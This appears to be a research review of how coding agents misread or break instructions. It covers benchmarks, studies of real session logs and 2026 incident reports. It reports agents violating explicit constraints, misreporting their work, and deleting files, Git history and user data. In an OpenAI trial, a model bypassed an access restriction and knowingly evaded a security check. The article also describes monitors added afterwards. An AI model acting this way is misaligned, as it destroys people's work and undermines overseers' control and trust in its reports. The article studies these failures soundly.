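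Writing down every requirement has limits as a remedy, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. Models met a single requirement 98.7 percent of the time, but with 19 in the same prompt, average compliance fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama. That means an average output breaks about three of the 19 requirements with GPT-4o and about four with Llama.

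Some of the requirements conflicted, such as when making a product description easy to skim interfered with other formatting rules. But GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3 points with no obvious conflict. A sentence added to a prompt to repair one failure may therefore weaken several older rules. Instruction files for coding agents often grow through such additions.

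Yang and colleagues then tested two methods for choosing which requirements to state and how to state them. The first rewrites the prompt repeatedly, using a separate score for each requirement as feedback. The second searches for the best subset of requirements to state and leaves the rest to the model's default behavior. On Llama, with prompts that began with 19 requirements, the first method raised average compliance by 5.8 points and the second by 3.8. The second also shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent. Two existing tools that lacked separate scores for each requirement helped slightly on two products and did slightly worse than no change on the third.

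With the better of the two methods, Llama still broke about one requirement in seven. Both methods also need a working check for every requirement, including the unstated ones, so they can only manage requirements that somebody has already discovered. Newer models can probably follow longer lists of requirements than the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, but that doesn't help with requirements nobody thought to list.

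### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often add requirements after seeing a first attempt. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models properly use requirements that arrive late. They split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per message.

In the first version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while two melt every 15 minutes. With all the facts, the answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. When the facts come one at a time, the melting comes last, so a model that has already answered "three hours" has to discard that answer and start again.

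The experiment covered six tasks, each with 90 to 120 instructions: writing Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, answers to arithmetic problems, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. A language model played the user, choosing whichever piece best fitted the conversation so far. The assistant received no warning that the first message was incomplete. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a list, to test whether the rewording alone lowered performance.

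The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each form of delivery, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI; Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic; Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google; Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout from Meta; and OLMo 2 13B, Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Command A from four other developers.

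Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split across several messages. Scores were on average 39 percent lower than with the original instruction. When the same pieces came in a single message, scores stayed at about 95 percent of the original level, so rewording explains little of the drop. The scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, show how much the drop varied by task.

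| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

If anything, the scoring favoured the conversations, because an assistant could attempt an answer after every message and received credit for its best one. It had only one attempt when given a single message.

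### Lost ability or lost consistency

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do the task or does it less consistently. Laban and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by comparing the ten runs of each instruction. They call the 90th percentile of the scores aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles unreliability. When instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16 percent on average and unreliability rose by 112 percent. For a typical instruction, the scores of good and bad runs differed by about 50 points.

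Four of the tasks have pass-or-fail scores. Under these definitions, a model that solves such a task in five runs out of ten has perfect aptitude and the worst possible unreliability, because its 90th percentile is 100 and its 10th percentile is 0. A fall from ten successes to five counts entirely as an increase in unreliability. That is a fair description if the question is whether the model can ever succeed, but it is less comforting to a user who has the conversation only once.

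Laban and colleagues attribute the problem to several behaviors. Models attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on that answer after new information has contradicted it. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Long replies add to the problem because they contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better than the others, and their replies were a third longer.

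Repeating the requirements helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when each message gave one piece of the instruction, and 65.3 when each message also repeated all the earlier pieces. It reached 76.6 when the user ended the conversation by listing everything again and asking for another try. It scored 90.9 when given the same list at the start of a fresh conversation. This difference of about 14 points is a good reason to restart after a misunderstanding instead of continuing to correct the model. Warning the model that the conversation would be incomplete at first added only about one point.

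Scores hardly changed on one further task, in which the researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time. A model can translate most sentences without knowing the next one, so a new piece rarely affects the translation so far. In software, however, a late requirement can change the design of everything already written.

### Results on newer models

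The committee that gave the paper an award at ICLR, a machine learning conference, discussed whether the models it tested were too old. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that the committee still considered the conclusions relevant to the best current models. Laban's team has also repeated the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python.

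Coding agents show a similar pattern in longer sessions. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the best models solved roughly 50 percent of the tasks when they had the full description from the start, but 25 to 27 percent when a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually. They also used more steps and more computing in the gradual sessions. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which follows agents through successive rounds of work on the same program, suggests that the kind of error changes as agents improve. Weaker agents missed early requirements, while the strongest more often failed at making corrections or keeping existing features working. All of these measurements predate the models released in the autumn of 2026, so the current size of the drop is uncertain.

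Rewording a question can lower a model's score even when the whole question arrives in one message. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) covers ten models that answer questions with the help of a document search. With one common search method, rewording the question as a list of pieces lowered scores by 11.7 points out of 100. Spreading the pieces over several messages recovered some of that loss, because the system searched again each time. Without any search, spreading them out lowered scores by only 1.5 points. A large drop on one kind of task therefore doesn't reliably predict the drop on another.

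There is also evidence that models can unlearn the habit. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small models to wait or ask while facts were missing, and then to answer as they would a single complete message. On arithmetic problems, this recovered 75 to 100 percent of the lost performance. Each model learned from its own answers to complete instructions, so it evidently already had the ability. But the training and test conversations came from the same splitting procedure, and real users don't divide their requests so neatly.

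### How researchers test clarifying questions

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can ask about it before starting work. In most experiments on clarifying questions, researchers remove facts from a clear task or make its wording vague. A simulated user has the missing facts and answers the agent's questions. The agent then does the work, and the researchers score the result with tests the agent cannot see. Its score should fall between those of an agent that asked nothing and an agent given the original task.

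Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) applied this plan to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. GPT-5 rewrote the reports to hide some information, such as error messages, the expected behaviour or the software version. It also played the user. One model wrote all the questions before a second model began programming. The second model was always the same, so any difference in the results came from the questions. They trained their own small question-writing model, CLARITI, and compared it with two OpenAI models on 250 rewritten reports.

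| Source of the questions | Questions per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None needed (original report) | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI's questions led to 92 solved tasks and GPT-5's to 89, a difference too small to show that either set of questions worked better, but CLARITI needed 41 percent fewer questions. It recovered three-quarters of the performance lost when the instructions were made vaguer.

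The other main example, *ClarEval*, applies its three kinds of blurring (missing goals, missing constraints and vague terms) to each of 750 short programming problems. The simulated user follows a script, so every agent can obtain the same facts. For instance, an agent that asks about the order of a list receives a fixed answer.

In a separate test without questions, GPT-4o solved 89 percent of the clear problems and 9 percent of the blurred ones. Among the blurred problems, it solved 6.7 percent of those with vague terms, 9.8 percent of those with missing goals and 10.4 percent of those with missing constraints. These differences are small, but they make sense. A missing constraint can leave an obvious gap, while a phrase like "clean up" seems complete, so the model can pick one interpretation without detecting that others are possible.

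Making the instructions vaguer cut the agent's success rate by about nine-tenths in this test and by a little under half in the one with real problem reports. The drop depends on how much information the researchers remove and whether the agent can find it elsewhere, such as in the project's existing code. Neither figure is an estimate of how much vague wording lowers success in everyday work.

### When more questions stop helping

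Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that as the number of questions rose, success levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of them. They counted a question as answerable if its answer was in the original report but not in the vaguer version.

- A user can share the record of function calls that a program prints when it crashes, but probably doesn't know the order in which its internal components run.
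- "Which Python version?" has a definite answer. "What is the optimal version?" asks the user to do the agent's job.
- A user can write a ten-line script that shows the fault more easily than describe the whole architecture of the program.
- A user can run a command and paste the output, but can't say what would happen after a redesign that nobody has tried.

In each pair, the user can answer the better question by observing, copying or doing something. For a report of unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces were explicit or came from "glue", an internal device of the typesetting software that few people reporting the fault would know about.

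For both CLARITI and GPT-5, only about 37 percent of questions were answerable, and CLARITI got roughly one useful answer per task while GPT-5 got two. They still did equally well, probably because some facts help more than others. Error messages had the strongest association with success, perhaps because they point to the place in the code where something went wrong. Of CLARITI's questions, 26 percent were about error information, compared with only 10 percent of GPT-5's.

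Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that unanswerable questions hurt the agent's performance by filling its instructions with irrelevant text. When they trained CLARITI without a reward for answerability, the agent solved only 24.4 percent of the tasks, barely more than with no questions. This suggests they may be right, but other results fit the explanation less well. GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable than that version's, but they raised success to 29.6 percent. Questions from an early version of CLARITI were slightly more answerable than the final version's, yet the agent solved only 24.2 percent of the tasks, though the early version asked just 1.5 questions per task.

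Poorly timed questions also waste effort. *ClarEval* tested 11 agents. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message, and it obtained 95 percent of the missing constraints, each after 1.5 exchanges on average. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask one question, wait for the answer, and only then discover the next gap. It obtained 64 percent, after an average of 2.4 exchanges. The number of exchanges alone can mislead, because it leaves out constraints that an agent never asks about. CodeLlama-70B averaged only 1.6 exchanges but obtained just 39 percent of the missing constraints.

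An agent can also stop asking questions too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tests models on problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The models usually detected that information was missing but underestimated how much, so they stopped asking before they had enough to determine the answer. An agent that asks one sensible question may therefore still be working from an incomplete instruction, and the user may be more confident than before.

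### Planted gaps and simulated users

Gaps that researchers deliberately put in instructions may be easier to notice than accidental ones. Reviewers for *ClarEval* kept a deliberately unclear problem only if nobody could solve it without making assumptions, and the agents' standing instructions encouraged them to ask questions, so asking was always the right choice. In ordinary work, most requests need no question, and the dangerous ones may look complete. An agent told to "remove the unused settings" could not tell from the request that a backup program outside the project reads one of the files.

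*ClarEval* checked whether its wording was realistic. Two experts rated the naturalness of 50 blurred problems at 4.12 on a five-point scale, close to the 4.25 they gave real questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. But people who post there already know they need help, and a naturally worded problem can still have a gap that is more obvious than it would be in a real request.

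Experiments that deliberately withhold information can also treat unnecessary details as essential. For *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), eight people checked 504 conversations in which a task's constraints arrived one by one. They found that the list of facts a model supposedly needed systematically included some that only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. A model that sensibly answered without waiting for those facts would have looked hasty. After corrections, 423 conversations remained.

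Hidden tests have a related weakness, because they can only check requirements their writers knew about. If the original problem report also omitted something important, an agent could recover every planted fact, pass every test and still build the wrong thing.

Simulated users are easier to work with than real people because they have the relevant facts, answer immediately, and seldom misremember or change their minds. They also tend to be too uniform. According to *UserSWE* (2026), they usually keep one personality throughout, while real developers change their style from message to message. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) starts from the related complaint that people don't normally give an agent a detailed problem report. They tend to make a short request and refine it as the work progresses.

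One small study did use human judges. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) trained a small model to ask about unclear programming requests and had computing students compare its questions with those of the untrained version. The students found the trained model's questions more precise in 68 percent of cases, and they usually preferred the final answers that followed. But the requests were synthetic, and the students rated the questions without having to interrupt their own work to answer them.

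Laban and colleagues think their simulation probably understates the problem, because every simulated conversation eventually supplies all the necessary facts, and real ones may not. That is plausible, but real users can also object to a wrong answer early on. The simulated user didn't do this and moved on to the next piece of the instruction. An attentive person might say at once that three hours can't be right, because the snowballs are melting.

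## What logs of real coding sessions show

Some developers who use a coding agent for their own work save the whole conversation and publish it alongside their code. Nobody has deliberately left information out of the instructions or scripted the replies, so these logs show how ordinary requests go wrong and how much effort it takes to fix them.

The most detailed analysis covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). Researchers searched the sessions for breakdowns that a developer visibly objected to or corrected, and found 16,118, an average of 0.78 per session. In each session, the developer either used an IDE (an editing program with the agent built in) or typed requests on a command line, where people tend to hand over larger tasks.

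### How the researchers found the episodes

The researchers had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, read the conversations in three passes. It first extracted candidate episodes and described what the developer wanted, what the agent did and how the developer responded. Each description needed a supporting quotation, and the researchers told the model to record only problems that materially held up the work. It then checked each description against its quotations and rejected those that the quotations didn't support. Finally, it sorted the remaining episodes by type of failure, cause, damage and resolution.

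The middle pass rejected about 44 percent of the candidates. In more than a third of the rejected ones, the agent had supposedly failed to do something, but it might have done it outside the recorded chat. In another fifth, the agent had supposedly misread the developer's intention, but the developer had never objected. The researchers also tried a looser filter, which kept many more episodes. They read 30 of the additional ones and judged 27 to be false positives.

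When people checked a sample of the final episodes, 93 percent were genuine. If that rate holds throughout, about 1,100 of the 16,118 episodes are not genuine. Two researchers who independently labelled 100 episodes agreed 83 percent of the time on average, but only 65 percent of the time on the cause. The percentages for causes are therefore rough, even though they are reported with decimal places.

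### Misread requests and ignored limits

An episode can involve several types of failure, so the columns below add up to more than 100 percent.

| What the agent did | All episodes | IDE | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
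| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Misread intent is the category closest to misunderstanding. In one episode, a developer working on a web page of popular memes asked "could we paginate?" The agent made the page load more memes as the visitor scrolled down, and called this pagination. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent said there was no need to because the page already had infinite scroll. Both designs split a long list into portions, but the developer evidently expected buttons or page numbers.

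The researchers attributed 44.10 percent of the misread-intent episodes, and 15.36 percent of all episodes, to an underspecified instruction like this one. Taken at face value, these figures mean that developers who filled every gap in their instructions would still have faced most of the failures they complained about.

Agents broke explicit constraints for a different reason. In nearly three-quarters of those episodes, the researchers could say only that the agent hadn't followed a clear instruction. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them not to, and marked tasks as done without the required approval. One developer wanted a minimal change to allow empty values in a single database column, but the agent expanded it into a full migration. Rewording such an instruction may not help much, since the agent already had the information it needed.

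The categories overlap. About 39 percent of the episodes in which an agent did more than the developer had asked also involved misread intent. In one episode that the researchers counted as both, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted every slide in widescreen landscape.

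Constraint violations made up a larger share of episodes on the command line than in IDEs. Underspecified instructions caused 17.65 percent of episodes in IDEs and 11.15 percent on the command line. The two groups of developers also used different agents for different kinds of work, so the figures don't show that the interface caused these differences.

### How severe the failures were

These logs also provide a rare measurement of how common each level of severity is. The last column of the table shows the average number of sessions per episode at each level, based on all 20,574 sessions.

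| Damage | Share of episodes | Sessions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | about 1,600 |
| Effort or trust only | 90.50% | 1.4 |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% | 15 |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% | about 1,900 |
| Not visible in the log | 0.91% | about 140 |

Most failures wasted some of the developer's time and caused some frustration. Damage that was easy to reverse, such as a program that no longer ran, occurred about once in 15 sessions. Damage that was hard to reverse occurred in 11 episodes, or about once in 1,900 sessions. Because there were so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about one in 3,700 sessions to one in 1,000, assuming that the episodes were independent and the labels correct. At the central estimate, a team running 30 sessions a day would have one such episode about every two months.

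In most of the 11 episodes, the agent crossed explicit limits on what it was authorised to do. One agent finalised a software release without the required confirmation. Another rewrote a project's history in Git, the system that stores earlier versions, and deleted work that the developer hadn't yet saved there. A third downgraded essential software in an environment for training a model. In nine episodes, the damage affected other parts of the project or systems outside it. By contrast, about three-quarters of the easily reversed damage was in the code the agent was working on, where a developer can usually restore an earlier version.

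This pattern is a reason to prefer repairs that restrict actions. Publishing a release and rewriting history are both done with recognisable commands, so a check in code could require approval for them without anyone predicting why an agent might run them. A check is harder to write when the dangerous step looks like routine work. In another of the 11 episodes, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent's configuration change replaced the entire store of user accounts, destroying the existing users' data, and the agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the store again.

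The researchers classified that episode as a constraint violation, but the constraint they describe is one the agent should have inferred once the data loss was visible. Few people asking for a new login method would think to add that existing users must be kept. The first deletion might therefore have been a large misunderstanding, or the agent might not have known what its change would do. The second attempt is harder to excuse because it came after the developer had complained.

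The 11 severe episodes could account for most of the total harm, even though they make up fewer than one in a thousand. About 14,600 other episodes led only to wasted effort or lost trust, so the severe ones would outweigh them in total if each did more than about 1,300 times as much harm on average. If an ordinary episode wastes five minutes, that threshold is about 110 hours of work. Losing every user account could easily harm a company more than that, but having to reinstall downgraded software probably wouldn't.

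The severity labels are also uncertain. Two people labelling the same episodes agreed on severity 71 percent of the time. Under the researchers' rules, an unwanted change counts as damage once the agent has applied it, yet they classified the infinite-scroll episode under effort and trust only. Some of the 90.50 percent may therefore belong one row lower in the table.

A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, repeated the whole analysis on 500 sessions and found 362 episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340. The two models disagreed mainly about whether an episode had only wasted effort or had done easily reversed damage. Both classified less than 2 percent of episodes as doing damage that was hard to reverse. But 2 percent is nearly 30 times the measured rate of 0.07 percent, so this check can't rule out that the correct count was five or 50 rather than 11.

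### Who noticed the failures and who fixed them

Only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33 percent, had a resolution visible in the conversation. In 91.49 percent of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52 percent, and the agent corrected itself without being told in 2.99 percent. The logs don't show what happened in the remaining episodes. Many of the fixes probably worked, since developers are more likely to report that something is still broken than to confirm that it works.

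The 3 percent figure comes from episodes in which a developer objected. It shows that once a developer had to deal with a failure, the agent seldom resolved it alone. It does not measure the share of their own errors that agents catch, because an error that the agent fixed before the developer saw it would normally not be counted.

Agents did better with malformed commands, correcting about a fifth of the visibly resolved cases themselves. The computer rejects a malformed command immediately, usually with an error message, but a misread request may produce no such signal. The infinite scroll presumably worked as the agent had designed it, and only the developer could tell that it was the wrong feature.

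The researchers don't treat the low rate of serious damage as proof that the agents are safe, because developers were watching and stopped many mistakes before they spread. Stopping mistakes early is harder when an agent works for an hour in the background. Command-line sessions already show some of this difference, with 7.82 percent of damaging episodes affecting systems outside the project, compared with 1.60 percent in IDEs.

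### Fewer episodes, but recurring ones

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the fitted rate of episodes fell by about 0.8 per 100 developer messages each month. Some of that decline could come from the growing share of command-line sessions, which averaged 5.1 episodes per 100 messages, compared with 13.2 in IDEs. Better models and more experienced users could also have contributed, but the logs can't separate their effects.

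In both settings, constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of failures, while faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work made up a shrinking one. Because total failures fell, agents didn't necessarily violate more constraints than before, but this problem improved more slowly than the others. The researchers suggest that training rewards working code, which is easy to test, more effectively than it rewards respect for a developer's limits. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

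Failures also tended to recur from one session to the next. When a session contained a failure, the next session in the same repository contained one 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent when it didn't. Each type of failure also followed itself more often than chance would predict, about four times as often for malformed commands and 1.6 times as often for faulty code.

One explanation is that developers correct the immediate result without repairing the cause. If a developer tells an agent in the chat to use a different command, the next session may start without that correction unless someone adds it to an instruction file. But the same pattern would appear if some projects were harder than others, or if some developers complained more readily. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which corrections developers had made permanent.

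### Pushback in half of all turns

A second collection, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), counts pushback much more broadly. Its sessions come from developers who install Entire.io's logging tool, which links each conversation to the resulting code. The collection grew from about 6,000 sessions in April 2026 to almost 18,000 in September, from 707 repositories. The researchers who studied the 20,574 sessions took some of them from an earlier version of *SWE-chat*, so the two collections aren't independent evidence.

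In the current data, users of Anthropic's Claude Code pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. Together, these affected 50.2 percent of turns. In one example, a user asked the agent to update a README file, but it started running installation commands, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The combined figure was 44 percent in the first release, but the rates were fairly stable from January to September, so the increase probably doesn't mean that agents got worse.

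The combined figure is far higher than the five to 13 episodes per 100 messages in the other study, mostly because the definitions differ. Baumann and colleagues count every message in which the user resists or redirects the agent, including changes of mind that aren't the agent's fault, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". The other researchers left out minor friction and could combine several messages into one episode. The small model that labelled pushback for SWE-chat also agreed with human judgements only 79 percent of the time, even when it just had to decide whether a message was pushback. The 50 percent figure is a rough measure of how much steering agents need, and the rate of misunderstandings must be considerably lower.

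Agents asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns. They asked more often when writing code (6.8 percent) than when reviewing it (2.7 percent). Experiments with deliberately vague tasks suggest that agents can recover much of the performance lost to vagueness by asking good questions. However, the logs don't show how many of these corrections a question would have prevented.

Showing the user a plan seems to reveal some misreadings early. Requests by the agent to move from planning to carrying out the plan made up 0.1 percent of its recorded actions, but were the last action before 14.7 percent of interruptions. Users read the plan and redirected the agent before it changed any code. A plan can reveal a wrong assumption that the agent would not have asked about, if the user reads it carefully.

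Despite this friction, 87.5 percent of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success. Users can push back repeatedly and still get what they need. But 50 is a low threshold, because the language model that assigned the scores was instructed to give 50 to 69 points even if a significant part of the work was incomplete or the solution had a known defect. For the first release, Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest scores. Many had ended when the user interrupted before the agent produced anything useful. In others, the agent had done work unrelated to the request.

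### What the logs leave out

Studies based on user pushback miss the errors that nobody noticed. The programmer whose agent deleted the backup program's settings file didn't discover the problem until the next morning, so the log of the original session would have looked like a success. The developer noticed the infinite scroll only when trying to reach the next page.

Errors that users don't point out could be numerous. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found some kind of failure in 63 percent of them. In 79 percent of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. The user visibly reacted in 12 percent, and the remaining 9 percent were mixed. One very common pattern was the "silent mismatch", in which the answer served a different goal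 from the user's but was plausible enough that the user didn't object.

These proportions don't transfer directly to coding agents. Most of the conversations contained only one user message, so users had little opportunity to complain. In longer conversations, 50 percent of the failures were invisible. People also notice a broken program more easily than a wrong answer about history. But if half of the failures in coding sessions drew no reaction, the 16,118 episodes would represent about 32,000 failures. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests, the models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible.

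An agent can make its errors harder to notice by reporting that the work is finished. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), agents worked through chains of 20 requests and treated each request as done once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. The agents completed 51 percent of the chains when left alone, and 59 percent when an outside check flagged each failed request and they had one chance to fix it. A developer's complaint gives the agent similar information, but only if the developer has noticed the mistake.

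Developers may also correct small faults in the code within seconds and without comment, but they will probably complain if the agent ignores a direct order. The share of constraint violations among recorded episodes is therefore likely to be too high. SWE-chat partly captures these silent decisions by comparing what agents wrote with what developers kept. About 59 percent of agent-written code ended up in a saved version of the project. The rest includes drafts that agents replaced themselves, so it isn't all evidence of failure. But when the researchers checked 100 deletions of agent-written code, the code had not reappeared in any form in 92 of them. If a user abandons the agent's output altogether, the session never enters the collection, which inflates the success scores.

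Both collections contain only public repositories whose developers chose to share their logs. About 16 percent of the sessions in SWE-chat come from Entire.io's own repository. Few of these developers are likely to have used an agent on a system like a bank's customer database. Serious damage could be more common in companies that give agents access to live systems, or less common in companies that restrict agents tightly. Reports of individual accidents cover some of these settings, but they don't include the number of sessions without an accident.

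Even a complete conversation may not show why a failure happened. The researchers couldn't determine the cause in 26.85 percent of episodes, and in nearly half of those involving faulty code or inaccurate reports. Many logs contain the messages between the developer and the agent, but not which files the agent read or the state of the project. An agent that never checked whether another program used a file needs a different repair from one that checked and misjudged the answer, but the conversation can be the same in both cases.

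## Reports of single incidents

After a serious accident, the people involved can often work out what happened in more detail than a saved conversation shows, because they know which files the agent could reach, what its access keys allowed and what it did outside the chat. Four accounts from 2026 describe results posted in the wrong place, a law professor's deleted notes, 48,000 lost project files and a wiped company database. Only the first clearly involves a misunderstood instruction, although all four look at first like simple requests that an AI system misunderstood.

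### Slack or GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial of an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them as a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. After finding a better training schedule, the model followed the contest's instructions and got round a technical restriction on outside access to open the pull request.

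OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

A new employee would probably assume that "only to Slack" overrides a contest's general directions to entrants. OpenAI doesn't explain why the model did otherwise. The model may have ranked the two instructions wrongly or forgotten the one about Slack, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The repair depends on the cause, because better memory won't help a model that remembers both instructions and follows the wrong one.

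Earlier models apparently made the same mistake, but they gave up on the pull request when they couldn't get past the restriction, so nothing became public until a more persistent model replaced them. Harmless failures by one model are therefore weak evidence that its successor's failures will be harmless too.

A misunderstanding can explain why the model chose GitHub, but not why it continued despite a restriction that indicated what OpenAI wanted. Another incident in the trial was clearly not a misunderstanding. The model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted, and it continued after a security check blocked it. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the check.

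### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. Staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions over long runs. They also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. Users could also see more clearly what the model had done during a long session.

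OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command happened to time out without running, which may partly explain the low rating.

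The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. The safeguards were tested on the same failures that had inspired them, so their success is little evidence of how they would handle other kinds. As OpenAI notes, the model also doesn't behave the same way each time, so it may have avoided some of the old mistakes by chance. OpenAI's finding that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use is more relevant to future failures, though OpenAI gives no figures for this. Staff saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first several weeks after restoring limited access.

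OpenAI concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It wants developers to combine testing before release with limited trials, close monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model. This makes sense if there are many kinds of rare failure. But a conflict between a user's instruction and a project's standard instructions is not unusual, so testers might have anticipated it. The incident shows that one set of tests had a gap, but not that every possible set would have had it.

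### The professor's page numbers

In early November 2026, William Baude, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Chicago, went to lunch while Claude worked on his files. He later wrote on X that Claude had deleted "a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus"; PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces the post. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) dates the deletion to 4 November. In China, Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) dates the post to 6 November, which would put the deletion on the 5th, though the time difference may explain the discrepancy.

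When other users asked what he had told Claude to do, Baude replied that he had only asked it to update the page numbers in some old class notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* and other reports took this to mean numbering the pages of the notes. But Claude told Baude it had found one incorrect page citation, which suggests that the notes cite pages in a book and that Baude wanted those citations updated. In that case, Claude may have understood the request better than the journalists did.

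Neither reading involves deleting a syllabus. Claude described the deletion as an accident and reported that it had not edited the notes. The lost files were the final syllabus for autumn 2026 and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. A clean-up step that matched too many files could have deleted them, but this is a guess. As Cross points out, nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it had access to his files. A misread instruction, a faulty tool and overly broad permissions all remain possible causes.

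Claude reported the loss before Baude noticed it. The two translations of its message differ on how bad the loss was. In PC Format's Polish version, Claude said nobody could restore the files. In Sina's Chinese version, it said nobody had restored them yet and asked whether Baude could do so through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. Baude then recovered everything from Dropbox, which fits the Chinese version better. He shared the story as a warning. Neither Sina nor Cross mentions any change to Claude.

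### A copy with links to the original

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project, despite an instruction to leave the original alone. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's article *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* includes the word "allegedly" in its headline.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-option data. Claude Code was supposed to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the working environment unchanged. The first ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding the "mirror", a test copy of the project.

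*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) explains the accident using the developer's own analysis. An existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The script left the junctions in place but erased the files they led to. It recorded 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds, and only 7,332 of those files belonged to the old mirror. The other 87 percent were the developer's working files.

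The script also damaged the folder where Git stored the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had the contents needed to restore the files, and the developer had no current copy in a remote repository. After the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

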